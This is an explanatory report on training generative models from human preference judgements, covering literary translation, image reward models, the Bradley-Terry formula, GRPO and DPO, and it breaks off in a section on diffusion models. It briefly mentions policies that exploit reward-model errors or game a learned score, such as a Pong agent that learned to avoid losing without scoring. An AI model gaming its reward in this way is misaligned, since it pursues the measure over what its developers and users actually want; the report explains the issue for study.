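# Training AI Models on Human Preference Judgements for Aesthetics, Translation Style and Other Qualities That Resist Definition

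## Why is taste hard to train, and what can human comparisons add?

Preference training adjusts a generative AI model, such as an image generator or a language model, using people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a test, such as whether a picture is beautiful, a translated sentence reads well, or an answer has the right tone. OpenAI's ChatGPT popularised its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The modern version dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it on simulated robots and Atari games some years before anyone applied it to a chatbot.

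### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Nathan Lambert's textbook *RLHF Book* (2026) introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and gets a point, called a reward, whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many attempts, it learns a rule for acting, called a policy, that gets more points.

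With a generative model, the policy is the model itself. It assigns a probability to each of a vast number of possible answers to a prompt and draws one of them every time it runs. A rollout is one complete output that the model draws during training, such as a whole translation or a finished picture. Training repeats a cycle in which the model produces several rollouts for a prompt, each rollout gets a reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-reward outputs become more probable. The model can learn this way without being shown the right output, as long as a person or system can recognise a good one.

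For some tasks, a short program can recognise a correct answer. If the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20, the program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on a few inputs with known results (the tenth number should be 55) and returns 1 if every test passes. Both are verifiable rewards. The check takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, so developers can run it on every rollout and train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. It is also harder to cheat than the alternatives below.

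### One sentence, two translations

Literary style offers no such check. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave readers the openings of 15 recent novels in two English versions, one by a professional translator and one by a pipeline of language models. A sentence near the start of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye* describes a failing body. The machine version has "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". Bill Johnson's published translation has "your legs won't do what they're told to", while the eyes "can't make out the world".

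Both versions state the same two facts. One reader wrote that the meaning of the machine's version was clear enough but that Johnson's wording was far easier and more natural to read.

A program couldn't reward Johnson's sentence over the other version by checking grammar, or by checking that the legs disobey and the eyes fail, because both versions would pass. A rule favouring plain, everyday words would choose correctly here but not elsewhere in the same study, where a reader preferred the machine's "violin" to the human translator's "fiddle" because it suited the context better. The right word depends on the scene, the speaker and the surrounding sentences, and nobody has a list of rules that covers all of that.

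Translation researchers have automatic metrics, but these are unreliable substitutes for human judgement. The oldest kind counts how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review of literary translation by language models in which such metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of the seven studies that reported both. Newer metrics that estimate quality without a reference tend to give higher scores to literal renderings of idioms, while a reader with a good ear would usually prefer less literal ones.

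In a direct test by Ferstler and colleagues, readers chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages about 300 words long. Every automatic metric tested, including a language model prompted to act as a judge, gave the machine version the higher average score. Passage by passage, the metrics' correlation with the readers' choices ran from about −0.08 to −0.32, where 0 would mean no relation. A policy trained on these scores would, if anything, drift away from what the readers liked. The sample is small, with 15 readers and two per book, and when the readers compared whole excerpts they preferred the human version by only 19 to 11, which could be chance. But the metrics did no better on the passages where both readers agreed, so a few eccentric readers are unlikely to explain the mismatch.

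Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that researchers usually validate a metric by testing how well it separates good translations from bad ones across many source texts. They found that the metrics they studied were insensitive to finer differences between translations of the same source. This is a weakness for reinforcement learning, where competing rollouts all answer the same prompt.

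Fiction has the same problem. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) points out that word-overlap metrics miss coherence and originality in stories. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent but poor text.

The division between taste and fields such as mathematics and code is not sharp, though. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts together with real-world verdicts on them, such as prizes, editors' picks, merged code and reader votes. They then built three kinds of predictor for those verdicts. The first used only what programs could measure in a text, the second also used a language model's scores on written criteria, and the third learned directly from the texts and verdicts. Any advantage of the third over the second is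 preference that people share but that nobody managed to put into words.

Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in most factual and technical fields, including code and mathematics, and between 61% and 85% in creative writing and peer review. Some mathematics tasks still had a gap of up to 26%, since people decide which proof deserves a prize even when software can check whether it is correct. Spangher and colleagues say they have only ruled out rival explanations for the gap and have not shown that it consists of tacit knowledge. Their data contain no pictures or translations, so the creative writing figures are the closest guide to this report's subject.

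### Why ask people to compare

If nobody can define a quality, developers could ask people to demonstrate it and train the model to imitate them, but the demonstrators' skill limits this approach. Only a writer as skilled as Bill Johnson could write his sentence, but many readers can tell that it is the better one. Lambert makes this point in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but someone who couldn't write either can still prefer one.

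Christiano and colleagues intended their method for these cases, where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot produce it. Their main demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward formula for a good backflip. The researchers trained the robot to do one by watching pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picking the better clip about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

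Marks out of five or a hundred require each rater to keep a steady scale in mind, which is a drawback even though they seem to carry more information than a simple choice. Early evaluation campaigns in machine translation used five-point scales but soon replaced them with rankings because raters struggled to tell a translation that kept "most meaning" from one that kept "much meaning", according to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020). Karpinska and Iyyer (2023), in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, add that marks from 0 to 100 are poorly calibrated, and that longer texts make this worse.

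The case against scores is weaker than it may sound. Translation researchers later went back to continuous scales. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier, in their experience, to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores from people, but their test of the two formats used exact scores and choices from the simulator instead of human ones. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better in the Atari games.

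Even so, the RLHF Book describes training on rankings as the norm, with ratings kept as side information. Some developers ask how much better the winner of a comparison was, as Anthropic's early work did with an eight-point scale, but reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Image generators often collect comparisons as part of the product by showing the user several pictures for one prompt and letting them select one. The choice is only relative, so the winning picture may still be bad.

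### From votes to a trained model

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. **Sample outputs.** The policy produces two or more outputs for the same prompt.
2. **Collect comparisons.** A person looks at two of them and says which is better. This is a pairwise preference.
3. **Fit a reward model.** A second neural network learns to give any output a score, such that the outputs people preferred get the higher scores. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers one output depends on the difference between the two scores.
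4. **Train the policy.** The policy produces fresh rollouts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable.

Suppose a translation model has produced both versions of the Myśliwski sentence and a reader picks the second. Training the reward model on that choice raises the second version's score relative to the first's. After training on thousands of choices about other sentences, the reward model can score a passage that no person has read, and the score may reflect something like natural phrasing.

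The steps work best when repeated, because the policy's outputs change as it learns, and votes on old outputs may be a poor guide to new ones. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

### Three kinds of sparseness

Researchers often call human feedback sparse. The word covers three separate shortages, and it helps to keep them apart.

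One judgement covers a whole output. A 300-word passage in the study by Ferstler and colleagues is about 370 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A language model picks those tokens one after another, but a reader votes once on the whole passage. Similarly, some image generators turn noise into a picture over many small steps, and a person gives one judgement of the finished picture.

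People judge only a few of a model's outputs. In the robot and Atari experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This was deliberate, because having a person reward everything would have been far too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, also reports that judging whole stretches of behaviour drastically reduces human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge each robot clip. Literary judgement is slower, and Ferstler and colleagues paid about $4,000 for their 772 passage comparisons, although the fee also covered close reading of the full excerpts and written comments.

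A preference judgement doesn't record why the reader chose one version over another. The reader who picks Johnson's sentence might be responding to its rhythm, its idiom or the switch from "his" to "your", but the vote is the same in every case. Readers can often point to their reasons. Ferstler and colleagues asked theirs to highlight good and poor phrases, and the version with the better balance of highlighted words was also the reader's choice in 691 of 755 judgements. Ordinary preference data leaves out this detail. According to Lambert, it combines tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the influence of the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

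The reward model mainly compensates for the small number of outputs that people judge, by using their votes to predict a score for every rollout. It also helps a little when raters don't give reasons, since a feature that often appears among the winners will tend to raise the score even if no rater mentions it. But the policy then learns mostly from predictions of human judgement, so it also learns the reward model's errors about what people prefer. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts, then used it to score the policy's outputs during training on 31,000 prompts.

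### Where preference training fits today

Preference training is rarely the only training a model gets after its initial training on huge amounts of data. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good outputs, and is now used alongside verifiable-reward training. The RLHF Book gives the following figures for three well-documented language models.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Verifiable-reward training |
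|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 10,000 examples | comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | none |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 1 million examples | about 1 million preference pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | over 100,000 reasoning samples, with about 800,000 more samples later | in the final stage, mixed with verifiable rewards | a large-scale stage on reasoning problems, and again in the final stage |

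DeepSeek R1, a model built for reasoning, uses preferences mostly for refinement after training on mathematics and code. The companies that make the strongest commercial models have not published their full training methods, but Lambert describes many rounds of training that mix these approaches.

Human preferences can play a larger part in training image generators. *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens* describes how Tencent trained the model, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples that people had annotated, then directly on pairs of better and worse pictures, and then with reinforcement learning against reward models for how pleasing a picture looks.

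## How do many people's comparisons become one reward score?

The Bradley-Terry formula, the usual link between votes and scores, dates from 1952 and takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) is the score of output A, the formula is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

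### Scores from 200 votes

Suppose 100 people compare pictures A and B, and 70 of them prefer A. Another 100 people compare B with C, and 60 prefer B. Working backwards through the formula, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A leads B by ln(70/30), or 0.85, and B leads C by ln(60/40), or 0.41. A therefore leads C by the sum of the two, about 1.25. The sigmoid turns that into a prediction that 78% of people would prefer A to C, even though nobody compared them.

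| Pair | Share preferring the first picture | Score gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% (from votes) | 0.85 | 147 |
| B and C | 60% (from votes) | 0.41 | 70 |
| A and C | 78% (predicted) | 1.25 | 218 |

The last column uses Elo points, a scale from chess that public leaderboards of AI models also use. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. Elo gains sound larger than they are. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 69 points for one image generator, which means people would prefer the new version to the old one about 60% of the time.

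Only the differences between scores have meaning, since adding 100 to all three would not change any prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this holds separately for every prompt. If a reward model gives 9 to a picture of a horse and 7 to a picture of a street, the horse isn't necessarily the better picture, because voters only compared horses with horses and streets with streets.

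### The training loss

With three pictures, anyone can work out the scores on paper. With a million votes, a computer searches for the scores that make the votes least surprising, by minimising this loss over all of them:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss on a vote is 0.13 if the winner was ahead by 2 points, 0.69 if the scores were level, and 2.13 if the winner was behind by 2. The less expected a result is, the more the vote shifts the two scores. In the example, 70 votes raise A's score relative to B's and 30 votes lower it. These shifts cancel out when the model gives A a 70% chance of winning.

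If all the votes for a pair go one way, nothing in the loss limits the gap between the two scores. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Z-Reward*, because the gap can keep widening even when the two pictures deserve nearly the same mark. Their annotators at Alibaba instead give marks from 1 to 5 in half points, and the reward model learns to match the difference between the marks. Raters must then keep to a steady scale again, and the team helps them do so with 15 to 20 example pictures for every mark on every criterion.

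### Scoring outputs that nobody has judged

Scores for existing pictures don't help train a policy that makes new ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares chatbot rankings with reward-model data. It cites a leaderboard that ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model data, each output typically appears in a single comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for every output.

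The solution is to calculate the score from features of the output. Statisticians were doing this by 1973. It is like estimating a new football team's strength from its line-up before it has played. A vote about one picture of a misty forest then also changes the predicted scores of other pictures of misty forests.

In a modern reward model, a neural network finds the features. *HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image reward model that starts from a pretrained vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, called the backbone. The backbone processes the prompt and the picture together, and a small network on top, the scoring head, turns the backbone's internal representation into a score. The score must depend on the prompt because a beautiful picture of a cat is a bad response to a request for a dog. During training, the network scores the winning and losing pictures separately,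 the loss compares the two scores, and the correction changes both the head and the backbone. Ban and colleagues use a simpler head, a single linear layer on a 27-billion-parameter backbone.

The backbone greatly affects how well the model predicts people's votes. When Ma and colleagues trained on the same votes with CLIP as the backbone, an older model that matches pictures to captions, the result agreed with 63.5% of held-out votes, compared with about 76% for the 7-billion-parameter backbone.

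But a strong backbone doesn't predict human preferences well without preference training. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a similar vision-language model that had no such training whether each picture was a good image of its prompt. Its answers matched human votes 56.6% of the time on a test set where HPSv3 reached 66.8%. They also found that preference training weakens a backbone's ability to tell what is where in a picture, one of several flaws that matter later, when a policy trains against the score.

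### Collecting and cleaning the votes

Some voters click without looking. If a fifth of the voters in the example chose at random, A's share against B would fall from 70% to 66%, and the score gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.66, but the pictures would stay in the same order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right. That is enough for picking the best of several outputs, but reinforcement learning algorithms often use the size of the gaps as well, so random votes can still weaken the training signal.

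Ma and colleagues screened their raters with a test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, and each candidate had to match them on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A person guessing at random would pass about 6 times in 1,000. An attentive person who dislikes what the artists like would also fail, so the test removes careless raters but also narrows the range of tastes the score reflects.

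Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% went into training. Votes from users of the image generator Midjourney, who had picked a favourite from several pictures, did not go through this step. If filtering for agreement leaves mostly clear wins, the model's score gaps probably overstate how much an ordinary group of voters would agree. Ban and colleagues, who had about 5 million votes from a public leaderboard, instead filtered out careless voters and poor prompts.

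Position can also sway a vote. If people tend to favour the picture on the left, showing each picture on a random side stops that bias from helping any one picture on average, though it still slightly shrinks the gaps between scores. A developer who has recorded the positions can account for the bias by adding a constant to the left-hand picture's score in the formula, much as sports statisticians allow for home advantage. Position also sways AI judges, so Ban and colleagues show them each pair in both orders.

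Some voting pages let people declare a tie with an "about the same" button, and others force a choice. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on order effects in AI rankings, fits the Bradley-Terry formula to 1,689 human votes on chatbot answers and counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together. If a dataset records only wins and losses, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

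### Letting the model be unsure

HPSv3's second way to deal with doubtful votes is to predict a mean score and a spread for each picture, which define a bell curve of plausible scores. The probability that the chosen picture wins is the sigmoid of the score difference, averaged over both curves. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Suppose picture A has a mean score 2 points above B's. Without any spread, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If both pictures' scores have a spread (standard deviation) of 2, the chance drops to about 73%. A vote for B then adds about 1.3 to the training loss instead of 2.1, so a surprising or mistaken vote distorts the means less. The network can learn to predict a wide spread for kinds of pictures that people find hard to judge.

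The gain was small. With the same backbone, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test set, and from 70.6% to 72.8% on votes collected for an earlier reward model, PickScore. Ma and colleagues had already filtered out many doubtful pairs, which may be why the new loss helped so little.

Jin and colleagues also predict a range of scores, with a probability for each point on their scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach.

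### How often reward models agree with people

Researchers usually test a reward model by holding back some votes and counting how often the model gives the winner the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested several models on four sets of held-out votes, each named after the reward model or dataset it came with.

| Model | HPDv3 votes | HPDv2 votes | PickScore votes | ImageReward votes |
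|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no preference training) | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Ma and colleagues put the average agreement between raters of HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, at 76.5%, almost the same as the model's 76.9%. A model can exceed the agreement rate between raters, so these similar figures don't show that HPSv3 has reached the human limit. Raters of the older HPDv2 dataset agreed only 59.9% of the time, yet HPSv3 matched 85.4% of its test labels. This is probably because a test label combines several people's votes, and a model can match the majority more often than one person matches another.

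These figures may also overstate reward models' accuracy, because many of the test pairs match an image from a good generator with one from a poor generator. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare 500 pairs made with a single generator. With ties left out, HPSv2 agreed with people 55.6% of the time, PickScore 57.6%, and their own reward model 59.5%. The sample is too small to rank the three, and the prompts and annotators differ from those of the other tests. Still, all three were much closer to chance than on HPDv2, where they scored 80% to 83%. Reinforcement learning resembles the single-generator test, since all the rollouts for a prompt come from the same policy.

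Jin and colleagues report 89.6% for their best model. They tested it on an internal set where several people scored each picture and the team dropped the highest and lowest scores, so the result doesn't belong in the same table as the others.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

Developers train these models on pairs of outputs, then use them as pointwise scorers, which score one output at a time. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes many image reward models this way. A pairwise judge instead sees both outputs together and decides which is better. The judge in *RubricRM* (2026), for example, reads the prompt and both images, writes weighted criteria, scores each image on each criterion, and picks the one with the higher total.

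Seeing both outputs together should help with small differences. The annotators for Z-Reward first scored pictures one by one, then compared those with similar scores side by side and raised or lowered some scores by half a point. A pointwise scorer rates each output separately, without this comparison.

A pointwise scorer's advantage is speed. Ban and colleagues generate 24 pictures per prompt during training. A pointwise scorer needs 24 runs to score them, while a judge that compared every pair would need 276, or 552 to cover both orders. A pointwise scorer also can't favour the left-hand picture, because it scores each picture separately.

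Judges that reason in words before deciding are slower still, though they can be more accurate. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model in *RationalRewards* (2026) beat every open pointwise scorer it was compared with on three benchmarks. Jin and colleagues kept most of the accuracy without the delay. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reason about each picture, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores without the reasoning. The smaller model reached 88.6%, one point below the larger.

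### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from three assumptions. Every output has one fixed true value for its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to each output's value and chooses the output with the higher total. The differences between those biases are independent and follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. A rater therefore chooses output A over output B whenever their net bias towards B is smaller than A's lead in true value, and the probability of that is the sigmoid of the lead.

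The exact shape of the bell curve hardly matters. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a different formula based on the normal distribution, and with the votes from the example it also predicts that A beats C 78% of the time.

Independence is a stronger assumption. If one tired rater casts 50 of the 100 votes, or if most raters follow the same fashion for glossy lighting, the votes contain less information than 100 independent votes would. The assumption of a fixed true value is also doubtful. Lambert argues that preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is framed. He adds that human feedback almost entirely fails to meet the conditions of the classic theorem for representing preferences by a single number, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947.

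One of those conditions is consistency. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. *REBEL* (2024) shows that no reward score can represent a cycle, because r(A) would have to be above r(B), r(B) above r(C), and r(C) above r(A). If each picture in such a cycle beats the next by two votes to one, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the model learns nothing from the votes. Cycles can arise when people judge different pairs by different features, or when a dataset pools groups with opposed tastes.

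How often this happens is less clear. *REBEL* treats high disagreement between annotators as a sign of it, but disagreement alone is weak evidence, because a 60 to 40 split is also consistent with two close scores.

### One score or several?

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) call a single reward score "the wrong shape for the job". They object partly because it cannot represent cyclic preferences, but they worry more that a policy trained against one number will improve whichever aspect of quality affects that number most and neglect the others.

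Their alternative gives each answer a position in three separate planes and compares answers within each plane. The model can represent cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, by placing answers around a circle in a plane so that each beats the next. During training, the method scores each answer against the others in every plane, rescales the three scores so that none can dominate, and adds them up.

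In a test on a language model with 8 billion parameters, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons against a reference model, after a correction for answer length. A similar reinforcement learning method with a Bradley-Terry reward won 41.9%. With one plane instead of three, the new method won 44.2%, so the extra dimensions seem to account for most of the gain.

These results warrant caution, though, because the judge was another language model, the prompts were general instructions, and the experiments used only one starting model and one preference dataset. When the researchers used the same three-plane preference model with two older training methods, the length-corrected results were slightly worse than with Bradley-Terry. So the benefit of richer comparisons depended on the training method.

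The best argument for a single score is that it makes good use of scarce votes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyses a case with K answers in which people's preferences fit one scale. A single-score model learns about an answer from all K − 1 comparisons that include it. A model that allows any pattern of preferences has to learn each pair separately, and the bound on its error is about √K times as large, or about four times as large with 16 answers. A policy can exploit those errors, so the more flexible model may be easier to game. But the calculation assumes that preferences fit one scale, which Umer and colleagues dispute. The choice depends on whether missing the preferences that one scale can't express is worse in practice than the extra errors of a more flexible model. For now, single scores take few resources and give developers useful results. Ban and colleagues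 still build on a Bradley-Terry score, although they add separate rewards for following the prompt.

As a compromise, Xu and colleagues built VisionReward, which splits the quality of a picture into 5 dimensions and 61 yes-or-no questions. They trained a vision-language model on human answers to these questions. The final score is a weighted sum of the yes answers, with weights fitted to about 44,000 human comparisons by the same logistic regression as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The result is still one number, but a developer can see which answers produced it. On the HPDv2 votes, VisionReward was slightly less accurate than HPSv2, at 81.7% compared with 83.3%.

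The separate dimensions are also useful for choosing training data. Xu and colleagues trained a video generator directly on pairs of better and worse videos, scored using a similar set of questions for video. When they chose pairs by total score, the generator's overall score rose from 4.30 to 4.52, but its score for following the prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.70. When they kept only pairs in which the better video was at least as good on every dimension, the overall score rose to 4.57 and the prompt score to 1.77. VisionReward did the scoring, so the experiment shows that the rule prevented a trade-off between measured qualities, but not that people liked the videos more.

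## How does a model learn from one score per finished output?

Suppose a reward model gives a thirty-word translation a score of 1.4. The policy chose those words one at a time, but the score doesn't show how much each one contributed. One good verb may have made up for clumsy wording elsewhere, or one wrong preposition may have spoiled an otherwise good sentence. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The most common training methods work around it by giving every word in an output the same credit and relying on large numbers of rollouts to average out the mistakes in credit.

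### The policy gradient

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, samples a translation, gets a reward for it, and moves the model's weights in this direction:

reward × the sum, over all tokens, of ∇ log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability that the model gave the token in its context, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the quantity after it. A positive reward raises the probability of every token in the translation, and a negative reward lowers it. The method only needs the reward as a number, so a program, a reward model or a person can supply it.

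Models learn slowly from raw rewards. If every translation scores between 5 and 7, REINFORCE raises the probability of all of them, pushing the poor ones up only slightly less than the good ones. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the score they would expect for that prompt, and call the difference the advantage.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network called the value model, which reads an unfinished output and predicts the final reward. If the prediction rises after a certain word, that word gets more of the credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes two drawbacks of the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

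### GRPO with four translations

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and the baseline is their average score. With four translations of one sentence, the calculation looks like this:

| Translation | Score | Score minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
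| A | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

The last column is the advantage in the original version of GRPO. Every token of translation A gets +1.41, including any bad ones, and every token of D gets −1.41. B and C have no direct effect, although their scores helped set the baseline.

Averaging across outputs still assigns some credit to individual parts. Suppose A and B contain the phrase "won't do what they're told to", while C and D have "refuse obedience". Training on A makes the first phrase more likely, and training on D makes the second less likely. If a stray comma appears in both A and D, the two effects on it roughly cancel. But if a misplaced adverb appears only in A, training reinforces it along with everything else in A, and only later rollouts can correct the error. This is one reason to sample many outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for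 each question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's textbook, reports that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than other methods because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group.

If all four translations score 1, every advantage is zero and the scores do not change the policy, whether the translations are all superb or all dreadful. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only the KL penalty then acts on the policy, pulling it back towards the starting model.

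A learned reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales any spread to the same size. Scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 therefore produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. Reward models are least reliable on close comparisons, such as those between pictures from the same generator, so GRPO can give a lot of weight to differences that are mostly noise.

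*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that the scores within each group converge late in training. Its method adds 0.0001 to the group's standard deviation, which prevents extremely large advantages when the spread is close to zero but has little effect when the spread is 0.01. Ban and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group of near-identical pictures produces small advantages.

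GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Once a token's probability has risen (for a positive advantage) or fallen (for a negative one) by a set proportion, such as 20%, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective until the policy produces new rollouts. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each output, so a token in a sixty-token translation has half as much influence on the update as one in a thirty-token translation with the same advantage.

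*Better Literary Translation* (2026) applies GRPO to literary translation. Its reward combines a learned score, usually between −3 and 3, with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. The reward also includes a penalty of 5 for output in the wrong format. BLEU stabilises training, but it also rewards the model for matching one translator's wording.

### Staying close to the starting model

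A policy that chases the reward alone can drift into outputs that the reward model has never seen and scores badly. Most methods therefore maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the policy than under the starting model. It is zero if the two models are the same. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among outputs where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

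The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

best probability of an output = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Suppose the starting model produces only two translations, a stilted one 90% of the time and a natural one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the stilted one 0 and the natural one 1.

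| β | Best probability of the natural translation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

With a large β, the policy still mostly writes the stilted version, even though the reward model scores the other higher. A small β makes the policy write the higher-scoring version almost every time, which is one way that outputs become more alike. The formula also shows that training can only reweight what the starting model could already produce, since an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only the difference between the two rewards matters, because Z cancels any constant added to both.

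Nobody can use the formula directly to write a translation, because computing Z would require summing over every possible output. Reinforcement learning approaches the same optimum by sampling outputs, though GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt.

### Training on the votes directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round Z, which they call direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their derivation takes four steps.

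1. Start with the formula for the best policy: best(y) = start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log[best(y)/start(y)] + β log Z.
3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which only uses the difference between the winner's and the loser's rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels.
4. Replace the best policy with the model in training, and minimise the usual loss on the votes:

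loss = −log sigmoid(β log[policy(winner)/start(winner)] − β log[policy(loser)/start(loser)])

The policy's own probabilities, compared with those of the starting model, replace the reward model's score. Training needs only pairs of outputs and the votes on them, so the policy doesn't have to generate new outputs.

For example, suppose 70% of readers prefer translation A to B, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85. With β at 0.1, DPO reaches that gap when the odds of A against B are nearly 4,800 times what they were in the starting model. If each translation has thirty tokens, small changes per token are enough to produce this, with each of A's tokens becoming about 15% more probable and each of B's about 13% less.

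The size of each update depends on how wrong the policy's implied scores are. A pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect, while a pair in the wrong order has a large one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO treats a whole output as a single choice, so it spreads credit over the tokens much as GRPO does. But if both translations begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, and all the credit goes to the part after they diverge. Two drafts that differ only in their last phrase therefore give a much more precise signal about which words mattered than two independent translations do. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that the same loss can also be derived by treating each token as a separate decision, but the person still judges the whole text.

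The drawback of these savings is that the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* provides some indirect evidence that this matters. It compared two versions of a simpler method, in which a model trains on its own correct answers to maths problems. One version used answers from the starting model, while the other kept drawing new ones from the current policy. They did about equally well early in training, but the version with new answers did clearly better later. The comparison didn't test DPO or style, but DPO's fixed pairs go out of date in the same way as the starting model's answers.

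### Image generation as a series of decisions

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. The policy gradient requires the probability of the finished picture, which is hard to calculate because many different paths through the noise can lead to the same picture.

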